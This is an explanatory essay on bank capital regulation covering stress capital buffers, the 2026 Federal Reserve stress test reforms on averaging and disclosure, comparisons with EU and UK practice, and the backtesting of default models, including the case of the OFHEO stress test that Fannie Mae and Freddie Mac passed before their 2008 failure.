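| Count lifetime losses on the deteriorated loans (IFRS 9) | +$1.75m | $5.32m |
| Count lifetime losses on the healthy loans too (CECL) | +$5.04m | $10.36m |

Regulatory EL uses a higher LGD than the accounting figure but a shorter time horizon, so under IFRS 9 the two differences partly cancel out. Switching to current PDs has little effect here because the example assumes a fairly normal economy. In a recession, the switch could add much more.

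Provisions and regulatory EL also differ for very safe borrowers, because the Basel Committee sets a minimum PD of 0.05 percent for all borrowers except governments. The minimum applies to regulatory EL as well as to the capital formula. If a bank's records suggest a PD of 0.02 percent, it can use that figure for its provisions but must use 0.05 percent for regulatory EL.

These differences also make it debatable whether the excess should count as capital. Under CECL, much of it covers defaults that the bank expects in later years. The bank can use it to absorb losses in a terrible first year, but must then rebuild its provisions for the remaining loans. Counting the excess as lower-quality capital, up to a limit, seems a reasonable compromise, although the limit of 0.6 percent is a judgment and doesn't follow from the formula.

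### A minimum to keep and a buffer to spend

Suppose a stress test projects $60 million of losses on the example portfolio. This is close to the $63.1 million that the Basel formula gives for a one-in-a-thousand year, but it builds up over nine quarters. Spread evenly, it comes to $26.7 million a year, and in the Basel model a single year at least that bad occurs about once in 57 years. Two such years in a row would be rarer, but we can't calculate how much rarer from the one-year formula. The recession in the stress test has no stated probability.

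Adding up the three figures would give

$4.5 million + $58.6 million + $60 million = $123.1 million

EL and UL can be added because UL starts where EL ends. The stress loss starts from zero, so it already includes the losses the bank would have had in nine ordinary quarters, about $7.9 million at the average LGD. It also includes many of the same defaults as the tail loss. At $450,000 each, the recession involves about 133 defaults and the one-in-a-thousand year about 140. Adding all three losses gives $123.1 million, which would require about 274 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers to default. Neither calculation predicts that many.

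Regulators add the buffer to the minimum, but this doesn't count a loss twice. The buffer is capital that the bank can lose during the recession, while the minimum is what it should still have afterward, when it has loans that could go bad and depositors who need to trust it.

Suppose the example bank earns $35 million after operating expenses during the nine quarters and plans a year of dividends worth 0.6 percent of RWA. Its capital falls by $25 million before dividends, or 2.7 percent of its $923 million of RWA. The stress capital buffer is therefore 3.3 percent, and the full CET1 requirement is 7.8 percent, or $72 million. A bank that starts with exactly that amount ends up at the minimum of 4.5 percent:

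| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| CET1 at the start | 72.0 |
| Dividends | −5.5 |
| Revenue after operating expenses | +35.0 |
| Loan losses | −60.0 |
| CET1 at the end | 41.5 |

(The example ignores tax and assumes that RWA and provisions end where they started and that capital is lowest at the end. A real US bank would generally use the standard weights, with RWA of $1 billion for these loans.)

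The $60 million includes expected losses, but the $35 million of revenue includes the interest the bank charges to pay for them. The buffer depends on the net fall in capital, so the bank doesn't have to fund those losses again.

*ECL regimes a volatile brew of risk and accounting*, a Risk.net article, reports that as CECL approached, US banks hoped regulators would recognize an overlap between provisions and the stress test. Measuring the fall in CET1 from the bank's actual starting point removes much of that overlap. A bank with an extra $5 million of provisions starts with $5 million less CET1, but it adds $5 million less to provisions during the recession if it needs the same provisions at the end. The projected fall is therefore $5 million smaller, and so is the buffer, unless the 2.5 percent floor applies.

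### Do banks pay twice for some risks?

The US dispute is mostly about operational and trading risks. The standardized calculation, which usually determines a large US bank's requirement, currently has no charge for operational risk. The stress test projects operational losses, so they can increase the buffer. The March 2026 proposal would also add an operational risk charge to RWA.

The Bank Policy Institute (2026), a trade group for large banks, and four other associations say that this charges banks twice. For eight large banks, they estimate that the two requirements together would total 20.9 percent of annual revenue, with 15.9 points from RWA and 5.0 from the stress test. In 2008, the worst year in their data, operational losses were 15.5 percent of revenue. They add that even this figure is too high for a single year, because the data assign later legal settlements to the year of the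 original event.

This comparison treats the whole 20.9 percent as available to absorb losses. If banks must still meet the 15.9-point minimum after a crisis, only the 5.0 points of buffer are available. A repeat of 2008 would use up that buffer and another 10.5 points of the minimum, less whatever the banks' earnings absorbed. The worst year in a record that starts in the early 2000s is also a weak guide to how bad a year can get. The associations have shown that the combined requirement is larger than the losses in one very bad year, but it would have to be larger still to leave the minimum intact after such a year.

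They have a stronger case on trading risk. The proposed market risk rules use expected shortfall, which already measures losses in extreme markets, and the stress test then adds a sudden market shock. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US research organization, also calls this "double counting". A bank may have to hold its loans for years, but it can sell many of its trading positions after a shock and might then need less capital for the rest. Supervisors have a reason not to rely on such sales, because banks that all sell at once can make a market crash worse.

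The regulators reply that they set the two requirements together. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* notes that the stress test changes the Federal Reserve proposed in November 2025 would reduce projected losses, and so offset part of the increase in risk-weighted assets. The agencies estimate that both sets of changes together would raise requirements by about 14.9 percent for operational risk and lower them by about 5.8 percent for market risk. The Federal Reserve considers the combined result appropriate.

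That answers a complaint about the total amount of capital but leaves the overlap in place. Two charges for one risk can add up to a sensible total, and capital protects depositors equally well whichever rule requires it. But the total may not stay sensible if the Federal Reserve writes a harsher market shock one year, because the buffer can rise while the market risk charge stays the same. The Bank Policy Institute therefore wants published limits on how the Federal Reserve chooses and changes the shock.

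The associations also point out a problem with the transition to new risk weights. Because the buffer is a percentage of RWA, the new weights can change its size in dollars even if the projected loss stays the same. If the new rules raised the example bank's RWA by 10 percent, its 3.3 percent buffer would grow from $30.5 million to $33.5 million, although the bank would lose no more in the recession than before. If RWA fell, the buffer would shrink even though the projected loss had not. The associations want the Federal Reserve to adjust each bank's buffer until a stress test has recalculated it with the new weights, which would correct the error whether RWA rose or fell.

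## Deciding whether a stress result should bind

When a stress test shows that a bank would lose a lot of capital in a recession, supervisors can investigate the weakness and press the bank to fix it, or they can convert the result directly into a capital requirement. A test meant to uncover weaknesses works best when the bank can't prepare for it, but a requirement worth billions of dollars looks arbitrary if the bank can't see how the supervisor calculated it. The Federal Reserve uses one test for both purposes, and its governors disagree about which purpose should take priority.

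### From emergency measure to annual requirement

By the fall of 2008, investors couldn't tell how much the large US banks stood to lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst. In 2009 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 of the most important banks against a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, describes the exercise in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Supervisors estimated loss rates for each kind of loan, checked the banks' data and assumptions, and published a result for every bank. Ten of the 19 had to raise capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of them found private investors within the six-month deadline.

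Bank shares recovered after the results came out, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. But the government had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it, and 18 of the 19 banks had already taken public money, just under $190 billion in total. It is hard to separate the effect of the results from the effect of government support.

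Congress required yearly stress tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve began a broader annual review of how large banks planned their capital. The review had a quantitative part, based on the stress test, and a qualitative part, in which supervisors judged the bank's planning. If a bank failed either part, the Federal Reserve could object to its plan and restrict its dividends and buybacks. A bank could have plenty of capital and still fail the review because supervisors thought it managed its risks badly. Banks called the qualitative part subjective. They also complained that because they couldn't predict the results, they kept more capital than they needed and paid out less than they could have.

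The Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020 largely in response to these complaints. It dropped the qualitative objection, moved the qualitative review into ordinary bank examinations, and set the buffer by a formula based on the projected fall in the CET1 ratio. Barr thinks in retrospect that this made the test somewhat less useful, because the Federal Reserve could no longer consider as many facts about an individual bank.

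The formula also gave the banks a legal argument. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds anyone. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised changes in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit, but bank trade groups sued that month, arguing that it should also publish the models and scenarios behind a capital requirement for comment. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) complained that the Board had known about the problems for years and acted only once litigation was inevitable.

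### The rules of September 2026

The Board proposed averaging in April 2025 and wider disclosure that October. It adopted both on September 30, 2026, with Barr casting the only vote against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, is the fullest account of the final rules. It is in Chinese and describes them as largely the same as the proposals. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Banks with large trading books will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the one that causes the larger loss for a bank will count. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment.

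Under the October proposal, the Federal Reserve (2025) would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, and the alternatives that staff considered. It would also publish draft scenarios by October 15 of the year before the test, allow at least 30 days for comment, and publish the final scenarios by February 15 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

### The case for opening up the test

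Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argues mainly on grounds of fairness and accuracy. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, one percentage point of buffer is $5 billion of capital. Before the changes, the bank couldn't examine the full model that produced the figure. It could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, but she says it had no meaningful way to appeal. She also expects public feedback to make the models more reliable, since outsiders can point out mistakes the staff missed.

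Her other complaint, which the banks share, is about "unreasonable year-over-year volatility". In June 2025 the Bank Policy Institute and U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the Federal Reserve to adopt averaging quickly for this reason, in *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* (2025). A bank whose buffer jumps unexpectedly may have to sell new shares at a bad price or cut its lending. To protect themselves, many banks keep a management buffer, which is capital above what the rules require.

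The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* suggests that steadier requirements might lead banks to shrink their management buffers and lend more. Barr also expects the buffers to shrink but sees this as a drawback, because that capital also absorbs losses in a crisis. The disagreement is about whether the extra capital was waste or protection, which depends on whether the required buffers are large enough without it.

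### The case for separating the test from the requirement

Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The comparison works because nobody expects the next recession to match the scenario, so a bank's result is useful mostly as a sign of how it would cope with other recessions. If the bank has rearranged its assets to do well in the published scenario, supervisors can no longer learn much about those other recessions from its result.

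He gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets spends $20 million on a three-month contract that pays $2 billion if share prices fall by more than 40 percent. The stress test assumes a sudden market shock, so its model counts the full payout. The projected fall in the bank's CET1 ratio shrinks by 0.4 percentage points, and under the present formula the bank needs $2 billion less capital, unless it is already at the floor. In a real recession, share prices might slide for a year. The contract would expire worthless, and a new one would cost far more because sellers could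 see the recession coming, so the bank might reach its worst quarter without either the hedge or the $2 billion of capital.

Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. But banks had bought them without seeing the full models, because a rough idea of the scenario was enough to game the test. The episode is therefore better evidence against tying capital to the test than against publishing the models, since banks would have had much less reason to buy the hedges if their capital requirements hadn't depended on the result.

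Disclosing the model could still make gaming easier. A bank that knows the model's coefficients can look for types of loan whose risk the model underestimates, and shift its lending towards them. If many banks find the same types, they all become exposed to the same risk. Publishing scenarios early creates a simpler problem. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in late October 2025 and measured banks' balance sheets at the end of December, which gave banks about two months to adjust them. A supervisor can fix this by measuring balance sheets before publishing the scenarios, but changing the date won't stop a bank from adapting its lending to a published model over several years.

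Barr also expects the models to become rigid. Banks keep inventing new products, but the staff will make fewer and later changes to the models if every major change needs public comment. He cites the official stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks before 2008.

Banks also have good reason to object in their comments when a model overstates their losses, but not when it understates them. If the Federal Reserve responds to those comments, requirements could fall year after year. Other people can comment too, but they have less money at stake and less data.

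The first round of comments gives little sign of a drift. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Federal Reserve made several changes to the 2026 scenarios after receiving comments and newer data. The Federal Reserve (2026) called the final versions "substantially similar" to the drafts. But the Board froze the buffers on the same day, so no bank's requirement depended on those scenarios. The comments on the 2028 scenarios will be a better test.

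Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says the drift began before any comments arrived. He calculates that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve presented changes to its revenue model as largely offsetting this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the new revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of their fee income and expenses, and banks would have reason to be optimistic. Since nobody had commented yet, the $115 billion is better evidence of what the Board wanted than of how public comment changes a model.

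### What Barr would do instead

Barr would keep the annual test and publish each bank's result, but the result would no longer set the buffer. For most large banks, the regulations would fix the buffer at 2.5 percent. The biggest trading banks would need more, perhaps through a tougher requirement for their trading books, so that total capital wouldn't fall. If the test kept showing that these fixed requirements were too low or too high, the Board could revise them through normal rulemaking.

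The legal reason for publishing models and scenarios would then disappear, and the Federal Reserve could change them at any time. It could also run more scenarios, since trying an unusual one is easier when no bank will have to raise capital as a result. When Barr was vice chair, the Federal Reserve ran several that had no effect on capital requirements, including one with stagflation, in which unemployment and inflation are both high. The Levy Economics Institute has criticized the main test for leaving out this kind of recession.

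Barr admits that fixed buffers would be "relatively less tailored" to each bank's business. In the 2026 test, First Citizens' CET1 ratio falls by 4.5 percentage points and Synchrony's by 0.1, yet both would normally have a buffer of 2.5 percent. Barr would let the Board impose an individual requirement in exceptional cases, based partly on the test and partly on judgment. First Citizens might be such a case. But if the Board did this for every bank with a large projected fall, it would again be setting capital from the stress test, but without a published formula.

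The banks reject the plan. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute told Banking Dive that it was "poor policy" and inconsistent with the law and with the Board's commitments to a federal court. But some critics of the new rules now hold a position close to Barr's. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the stress test has become too hollow to set capital requirements and should instead be a flexible tool for finding vulnerabilities.

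Senator Elizabeth Warren objects to seeking predictability at all: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Her objection seems right for a test meant to find weaknesses, but it is less convincing for a requirement that a bank has to plan for.

### How averaging works

The averaging proposal changes one term in the formula for the buffer:

SCB = the larger of 2.5 percent and (average of the last two projected falls in CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

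Suppose a bank's projected fall is 2.8 points in one test and 1.6 points in the next, and its planned dividends are 0.6 percent of risk-weighted assets. With averaging, its buffer is

(2.8 + 1.6) / 2 + 0.6 = 2.8 percent

If only the latest test counted, the bank would be at the 2.5 percent floor. Under averaging, it needs $1.5 billion more capital, given its $500 billion of risk-weighted assets.

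The Federal Reserve applies the 2.5-point floor only at the end of the calculation. If a bank's ratio falls by 2 points one year and 4 the next, the average is 3, because the 2 isn't raised to 2.5 first. The Federal Reserve leaves dividends out of the average because the bank chooses them and can cut them after seeing its result. It averages results for the smaller banks on a two-year cycle only if they take part in consecutive years.

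The Federal Reserve estimated from tests between 2019 and 2024 that averaging would make the yearly change in buffers 17 percent smaller across all the banks and 44 percent smaller at the largest ones. Ignoring dividends and the floor, averaging two results would halve the typical yearly change if each year's result were random noise around a fixed level. It would reduce the change by about 29 percent if every change were permanent and unrelated to the one before. The 44 percent is closer to the noise case, which supports the banks' complaint, but only weakly, because the data cover just six years and include a pandemic. The Federal Reserve expects both sets of final rules together to reduce the yearly change by about 50 percent.

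It considered averaging three tests, which would have reduced the yearly changes by about 40 percent across all the banks. But a bank that had sold a portfolio of risky loans two years earlier might still need capital for those loans.

### Averaging when risk is rising

The Levy Economics Institute notes that averaging is harmless when results vary around a stable level, but delays the response when they follow a trend. Projected falls have been getting smaller, so averaging would now make requirements slightly stricter. Once the falls start to grow, averaging will hold requirements below what the latest test implies.

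The table shows a bank whose projected falls match the combined results of the last three tests, then return to 2.8 points for two years. Its dividends stay at 0.6.

| Test | Projected fall (points) | Buffer from the latest test alone | Buffer with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8 (after 2.8 in 2024) | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 2026 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Next test (hypothetical) | 2.8 | 3.4% | 2.8% |
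| The one after (hypothetical) | 2.8 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

For this bank, the extra strictness disappears by 2026 because both methods give a figure below the floor. It would still affect a bank with larger projected falls. When the projected fall goes back up to 2.8 points, averaging leaves the buffer 0.6 points too low for a year, which is $3 billion for a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets.

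The April 2025 proposal also moved the date on which a new buffer takes effect from October 1 to the following January 1. With both changes, the bank in the table would reach 3.4 percent 15 months later than under the old rules. The Federal Reserve concedes that averaging may lengthen the lag, and it can recalculate a bank's buffer outside the normal schedule if the bank's risks change materially. Recalculating would help when a bank buys a risky rival, but it would do little about a risk that builds up slowly at every bank at once, the case that worries the Levy Economics Institute.

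Averaging and disclosure are separate reforms, although the Board adopted them on the same day. Averaging addresses most of the complaint about volatility without revealing anything about the models. Someone who accepted everything Barr says about gaming could still support averaging, and could think that steadier requirements justify the delay.

### Guidance in Europe, a confidential buffer in Britain

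European supervisors use the stress test to help decide how much capital a bank should hold, without a fixed formula. The European Banking Authority coordinates a test every two years. The banks project their own losses under a common method, and supervisors challenge projections that look too optimistic. For the large euro area banks, the ECB then groups them by how far their CET1 ratios fall. Each group has a range of possible capital add-ons, and supervisors choose a figure for each bank after looking at its circumstances.

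The result is called Pillar 2 guidance, after the part of the Basel rules that lets supervisors adjust capital for a single bank's risks. The guidance is added to the binding requirements and buffers. A bank that falls below it faces questions from its supervisor but no automatic limit on dividends. If the bank repeatedly falls short, the supervisor can turn the guidance into a requirement.

In Britain, the Bank of England combines the banks' projections with its own models. It uses the results to help set the countercyclical buffer, a binding requirement for all banks that rises when risks are building up. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also uses them to help set an individual PRA buffer for a bank whose projected losses exceed what the general buffers cover. The PRA can increase that buffer if it thinks the bank manages its risks badly. Barr cites this part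 of the British system, known as Pillar 2B, as a model for his individual requirements.

| | Who projects the losses | What the result leads to for a single bank | If the bank falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve | A buffer set by formula | Automatic limits on payouts |
| European Union | The banks, with supervisors checking | Guidance that supervisors choose from a range | Closer supervision, and possibly a binding requirement later |
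| United Kingdom | The banks and the Bank of England | A PRA buffer, set partly by judgment | Closer supervision |
| Barr's proposal | Federal Reserve | Usually no change in capital; an individual requirement in exceptional cases | Depends on which requirement the bank misses |

If a US bank has a full CET1 requirement of 8.9 percent and its ratio falls to 8.5 percent, it may pay out at most 60 percent of its eligible income. A euro area bank with the same ratio, binding requirements of 8.0 percent and guidance of another 0.9 percentage points has to explain the shortfall to the ECB, but no rule forces it to cut its dividend.

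This flexibility was useful in March 2020, when the ECB told banks that they could temporarily operate below their guidance and keep lending. But outsiders can't check whether supervisors treat similar banks alike, because the ECB doesn't publish each bank's guidance and the PRA buffer is confidential. A European bank that objects to its figure also has to argue with a supervisor's judgment instead of a formula, much as US banks did when they failed the old qualitative review.

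## Checking each number against experience

A bank learns every year how many of its borrowers defaulted, so it can compare its expected loss with what happened. It would need many centuries of records to check a one-in-a-thousand-year loss the same way. It can check a stress loss only if something like the stress scenario happens. A good record on one of these numbers is therefore little evidence that the other two are accurate.

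### A wrong estimate or a bad year

The usual check on a PD is the binomial test. The tester assumes the PD is right, works out how many defaults would then be surprising, and rejects the PD if the bank had at least that many. In the running example, the bank has 1,000 loans with a PD of 1 percent and expects ten defaults. If the companies defaulted independently, the bank would see 16 or more defaults in about one year in twenty. A tester who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would therefore reject the PD at 16 or more defaults.

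But the companies all depend on the same economy. With the Basel correlation of 0.193, about 37 or more default in one year in twenty, even though the PD is exactly right. Sixteen or more default in almost one year in five, so a tester who ignores the correlation raises nearly four times as many false alarms as intended.

The tester can bring false alarms back to 5 percent by raising the limit to 37, but the test then misses real errors. If the true PD were 1.5 percent, the bank would reach 37 defaults in only about one year in ten. Even at a true PD of 2 percent, twice the bank's estimate, the bank would pass the test about 85 percent of the time.

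A larger portfolio hardly helps. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) gives the number of defaults at which a tester should reject a PD of 1 percent, allowing a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. As default rates, the limits are:

| Number of borrowers | Limit if defaults are independent | Limit with an asset correlation of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
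| 1,000 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 7.55% |

A tester with data on 10,000 borrowers can detect quite a small error if defaults are independent. But when defaults are correlated, going from 1,000 borrowers to 10,000 barely reduces the smallest error the tester can detect, because the extra borrowers all live through the same year.

More years of data improve the estimate slowly. In the Basel model, the example bank's yearly default rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The average over five independent years would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the average over twenty years about 0.3 points, which is still large relative to a PD of 1 percent. Real years also aren't independent, since bad ones tend to come in runs.

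The Basel Committee's researchers concluded that no really powerful test of the level of a probability of default (PD) existed, and that correlation between defaults might make one impossible. They suggested using the binomial test as an early warning that leads to a closer look at the rating system, and benchmarking a bank's estimates against those from other sources, such as another bank or a rating agency.

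Testing whether a bank ranks its borrowers correctly is easier than testing its PDs. The tester sorts the borrowers from riskiest to safest and checks how many of the defaults came from the risky end. The accuracy ratio scores the ranking from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one, and tends to fall between 0.5 and 0.8. A recession that triples the default rate in every rating grade would make the PDs fail their test but leave the order much the same. A bank can therefore have good evidence that company A is riskier than company B and still be unsure whether either PD is right.

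LGD is harder to check than PD. A bank knows how much it lost on a default only after it has finished recovering what it can, which may take years, and only a small fraction of its loans default. The researchers thought that reviewing how a bank estimates its LGDs might be more useful than any statistical test of the results.

### How European banks' estimates have done

Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, tested the probabilities of default (PDs) that 45 EU banks assigned to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. They ran 2,250 tests, one for each rating grade at each bank in each year. When they treated defaults as independent, the grades that failed held 16.7 percent of the lending. When they allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years, the share fell to about 3 percent.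 Measured by lending, more than four-fifths of the apparent errors therefore depended on assuming independence, which is known to be false.

In the higher figure, small errors also count as much as large ones. One grade in the sample had 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54 percent, which implied about 146 defaults, but 166 borrowers defaulted. The grade failed the test, so all €29 billion of its loans counted as lending with a wrong PD, although a PD just 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated the effect of raising every failing PD just enough to pass. The banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio would have fallen by 0.10 percentage points under the harsher test and 0.04 under the more realistic one. For one bank in one year, however, the fall under the harsher test would have been more than 3 points.

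Across the whole sample, PDs averaged about 1.5 times the actual default rate, which suggests that banks were generally cautious. But in the lowest tenth of banks, which matter most to a supervisor, the PD was at most about half the default rate, and caution at other banks doesn't cover these banks' losses.

Repeated failures are harder to explain away than a single one. Among banks that failed the check in at least five of the eight years, almost 85 percent failed again in 2024. A fifth of all the banks never failed. Local recessions may account for some of this, because the banks lend in different countries. Still, a supervisor with limited time should probably start with the banks that fail every year.

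### Twenty years of data and a thousand-year loss

In the running example, about 140 companies default in a one-in-a-thousand year. Suppose the bank has gone twenty years without ever having that many. If its losses really stay below the cut-off with 99.9 percent probability each year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is

0.999²⁰ = 98 percent

If the true level is only 99 percent, so that losses pass the cut-off ten times as often, the chance is

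0.99²⁰ = 82 percent

The bank would probably have a clean record whichever level is right, so a clean record is very weak evidence for one level over the other. A tester would need about 300 clean years to reject the 99 percent level at the usual 5 percent significance.

A single breach would be much stronger evidence, though the bank might not survive to use it. The chance of at least one breach in twenty years is 2 percent at the higher level and 18 percent at the lower one, so a breach would favor the lower level by about nine to one.

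Pooling the records of many banks adds less evidence than the number of records suggests, because the banks all go through the same years. Fifty banks observed for twenty years make 1,000 bank-years, but if none of those twenty years brought a terrible recession, the other forty-nine banks add little to what one bank's record shows about a one-in-a-thousand event. Counting bank failures isn't a reliable check either, because most banks have more capital than the minimum, governments rescue some that would have failed, and others fail because of fraud or a run by depositors rather than bad loans.

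Forecasts of trading losses are easier to check than forecasts of loan losses. If a bank forecasts its daily trading loss at 99 percent confidence, the actual loss should exceed the forecast on two or three days a year. Supervisors count these days and can raise the bank's capital requirement if there are too many. Loan-loss forecasts use a much more extreme cut-off and get only one observation a year, so no comparable count exists.

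The evidence for the 99.9 percent figure is indirect. A few decades of data can roughly check the Basel model's predictions for less extreme years, such as the 37 defaults that the example bank should reach one year in twenty. But extrapolating from 37 defaults to 140 relies on the model's assumption of a normal distribution, so the model could be right about the 37 and badly wrong about the 140.

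Pooled data, such as the default records that the Basel Committee used, can help an analyst estimate the correlation. But an analyst who had data only from calm years would estimate too low a correlation and too short a tail.

The high confidence level includes a margin for error. This is sensible because nobody can test the number, but nobody can test whether the margin is large enough either.

### How a stress test can go wrong

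A bank can't refute a stress loss estimate with results from a mild year, but it can check the loss model behind the estimate in any year. To do this, it puts the actual unemployment rate and house prices into the model and compares the predicted losses with its actual losses. In a mild year, this tests the model only in mild conditions.

A model that predicts losses well in mild conditions may not do so in a crisis. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) explains that most models assume losses grow roughly in proportion to the shock. But in a crisis, losses can cause further losses, because banks that have lost money lend less and sell assets, which pushes more borrowers into default and lowers the value of other banks' assets.

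When a projection turns out badly wrong, there are three places to look for the mistake. The scenario may have been too mild or described the wrong danger. The loss model may have calculated the wrong loss for a good scenario. Or people may have drawn a conclusion that the result couldn't support, for example that a bank was safe because it had passed the stress test. Each mistake needs a different fix, since assuming a harsher recession won't correct a model that leaves out the loans going bad.

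### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

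The case is unusually informative because OFHEO had published its model, so Frame, Gerardi and Willen could rerun it in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* and separate the errors. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the two companies' business.

A test of the loss model alone used the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The model still predicted that about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default over two years, when the actual rate was about 2.0 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had put down less than 10 percent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40 percent. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely.

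Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter, using only data that would have been available at the time. This cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. They also tried a version with more variables, including credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. The table shows how much capital each version would have required for these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario:

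| Version of the model | Capital needed in the third quarter of 2008, as a share of the loans | When the need first passed the legal minimum of 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The original model gave its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. OFHEO probably left the model unchanged partly because the law required the agency to publish it in full, which made every change slow and cumbersome. This is the precedent behind Barr's worry that published models become rigid. But the law didn't forbid updates, and a regulator that published a new version every year might have avoided much of the problem.

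The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbors from 1984 to 1993, falling 11 percent from peak to trough, but the actual national fall was almost 18 percent. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default. With the actual price path and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a need for 0.67 percent of capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

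Frame and colleagues don't consider a scenario flawed just because reality turned out worse. A regulator could always write a scenario so extreme that every company that passed it would survive, but holding enough capital to pass would be very expensive. The rising house prices at the start of OFHEO's scenario are harder to defend, because OFHEO could have known from earlier research when mortgages tend to default.

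People also misread the result. The test reasonably covered only loans already on the books, since anything else would be speculation. But more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A pass in 2005 meant only that the companies could survive a housing bust with the loans they held then. Yet some prominent economists had concluded in 2002 that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

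Even the improved model has this limit. Taken literally, its results imply that the two companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital if the bust had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because the companies' lending standards had changed only modestly.

### What other tests missed before 2008

OFHEO's stress test was not the only one to miss the coming crisis. Borio and colleagues reviewed tests of whole banking systems and knew of none before the crisis that had identified the danger building up. On August 19, 2008, the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October.

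To see whether better use of history would have produced harsh enough scenarios, Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, looked at 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each one they built a simple model of economic growth from data available before the crisis, and took the model's worst past forecasting error as the stress scenario. They then compared the fall in growth in the scenario with the real one:

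| Crises | Number | Share in which the scenario was milder than reality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of strong growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of weak growth | 14 | 36% |

The sample contains only crises, so it can't show how often such scenarios would have been needlessly harsh, and the model is very simple. But the large difference between strong and weak growth supports the Federal Reserve's practice of writing a deeper recession into its scenarios when the economy is doing well.

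Alfaro and Drehmann also found that only a little over half of the crises followed weak economic conditions. In the others, the banks got into trouble first and the economy shrank afterward. Almost every stress test starts with a recession and estimates its effect on banks, so it may have cause and effect backwards. Lending booms make this problem worse, because banks are taking the most risk just when high profits, few defaults and rising property prices make them look very healthy in the figures a test starts from.

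Loss models fail more directly when a product is new. Before the crisis, many banks had no default history for securities backed by pools of loans, so they used the history of corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues repeated this approach for February 2007, assuming the worst default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as bad as the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further for every rating except the highest. Because the scenario was already so severe, most of the error came from treating the securities like corporate bonds.

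Borio and colleagues think stress tests work much better once a crisis has begun, because by then everyone knows roughly where the losses are and managers take bad scenarios seriously. The success of the 2009 US test fits this view, although the government's promise of capital also helped. That success isn't evidence that a yearly test can detect trouble in a boom.

### A pandemic and a bank run

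In early 2020 the Federal Reserve's stress scenario had unemployment rising to 10 percent. Actual unemployment was almost 15 percent by April, but government support, including loan guarantees and repayment holidays, prevented most of the loan losses that such high unemployment would normally cause. The low losses don't prove that the loss models were wrong about recessions without support, or that banks had enough capital to cope without that support.

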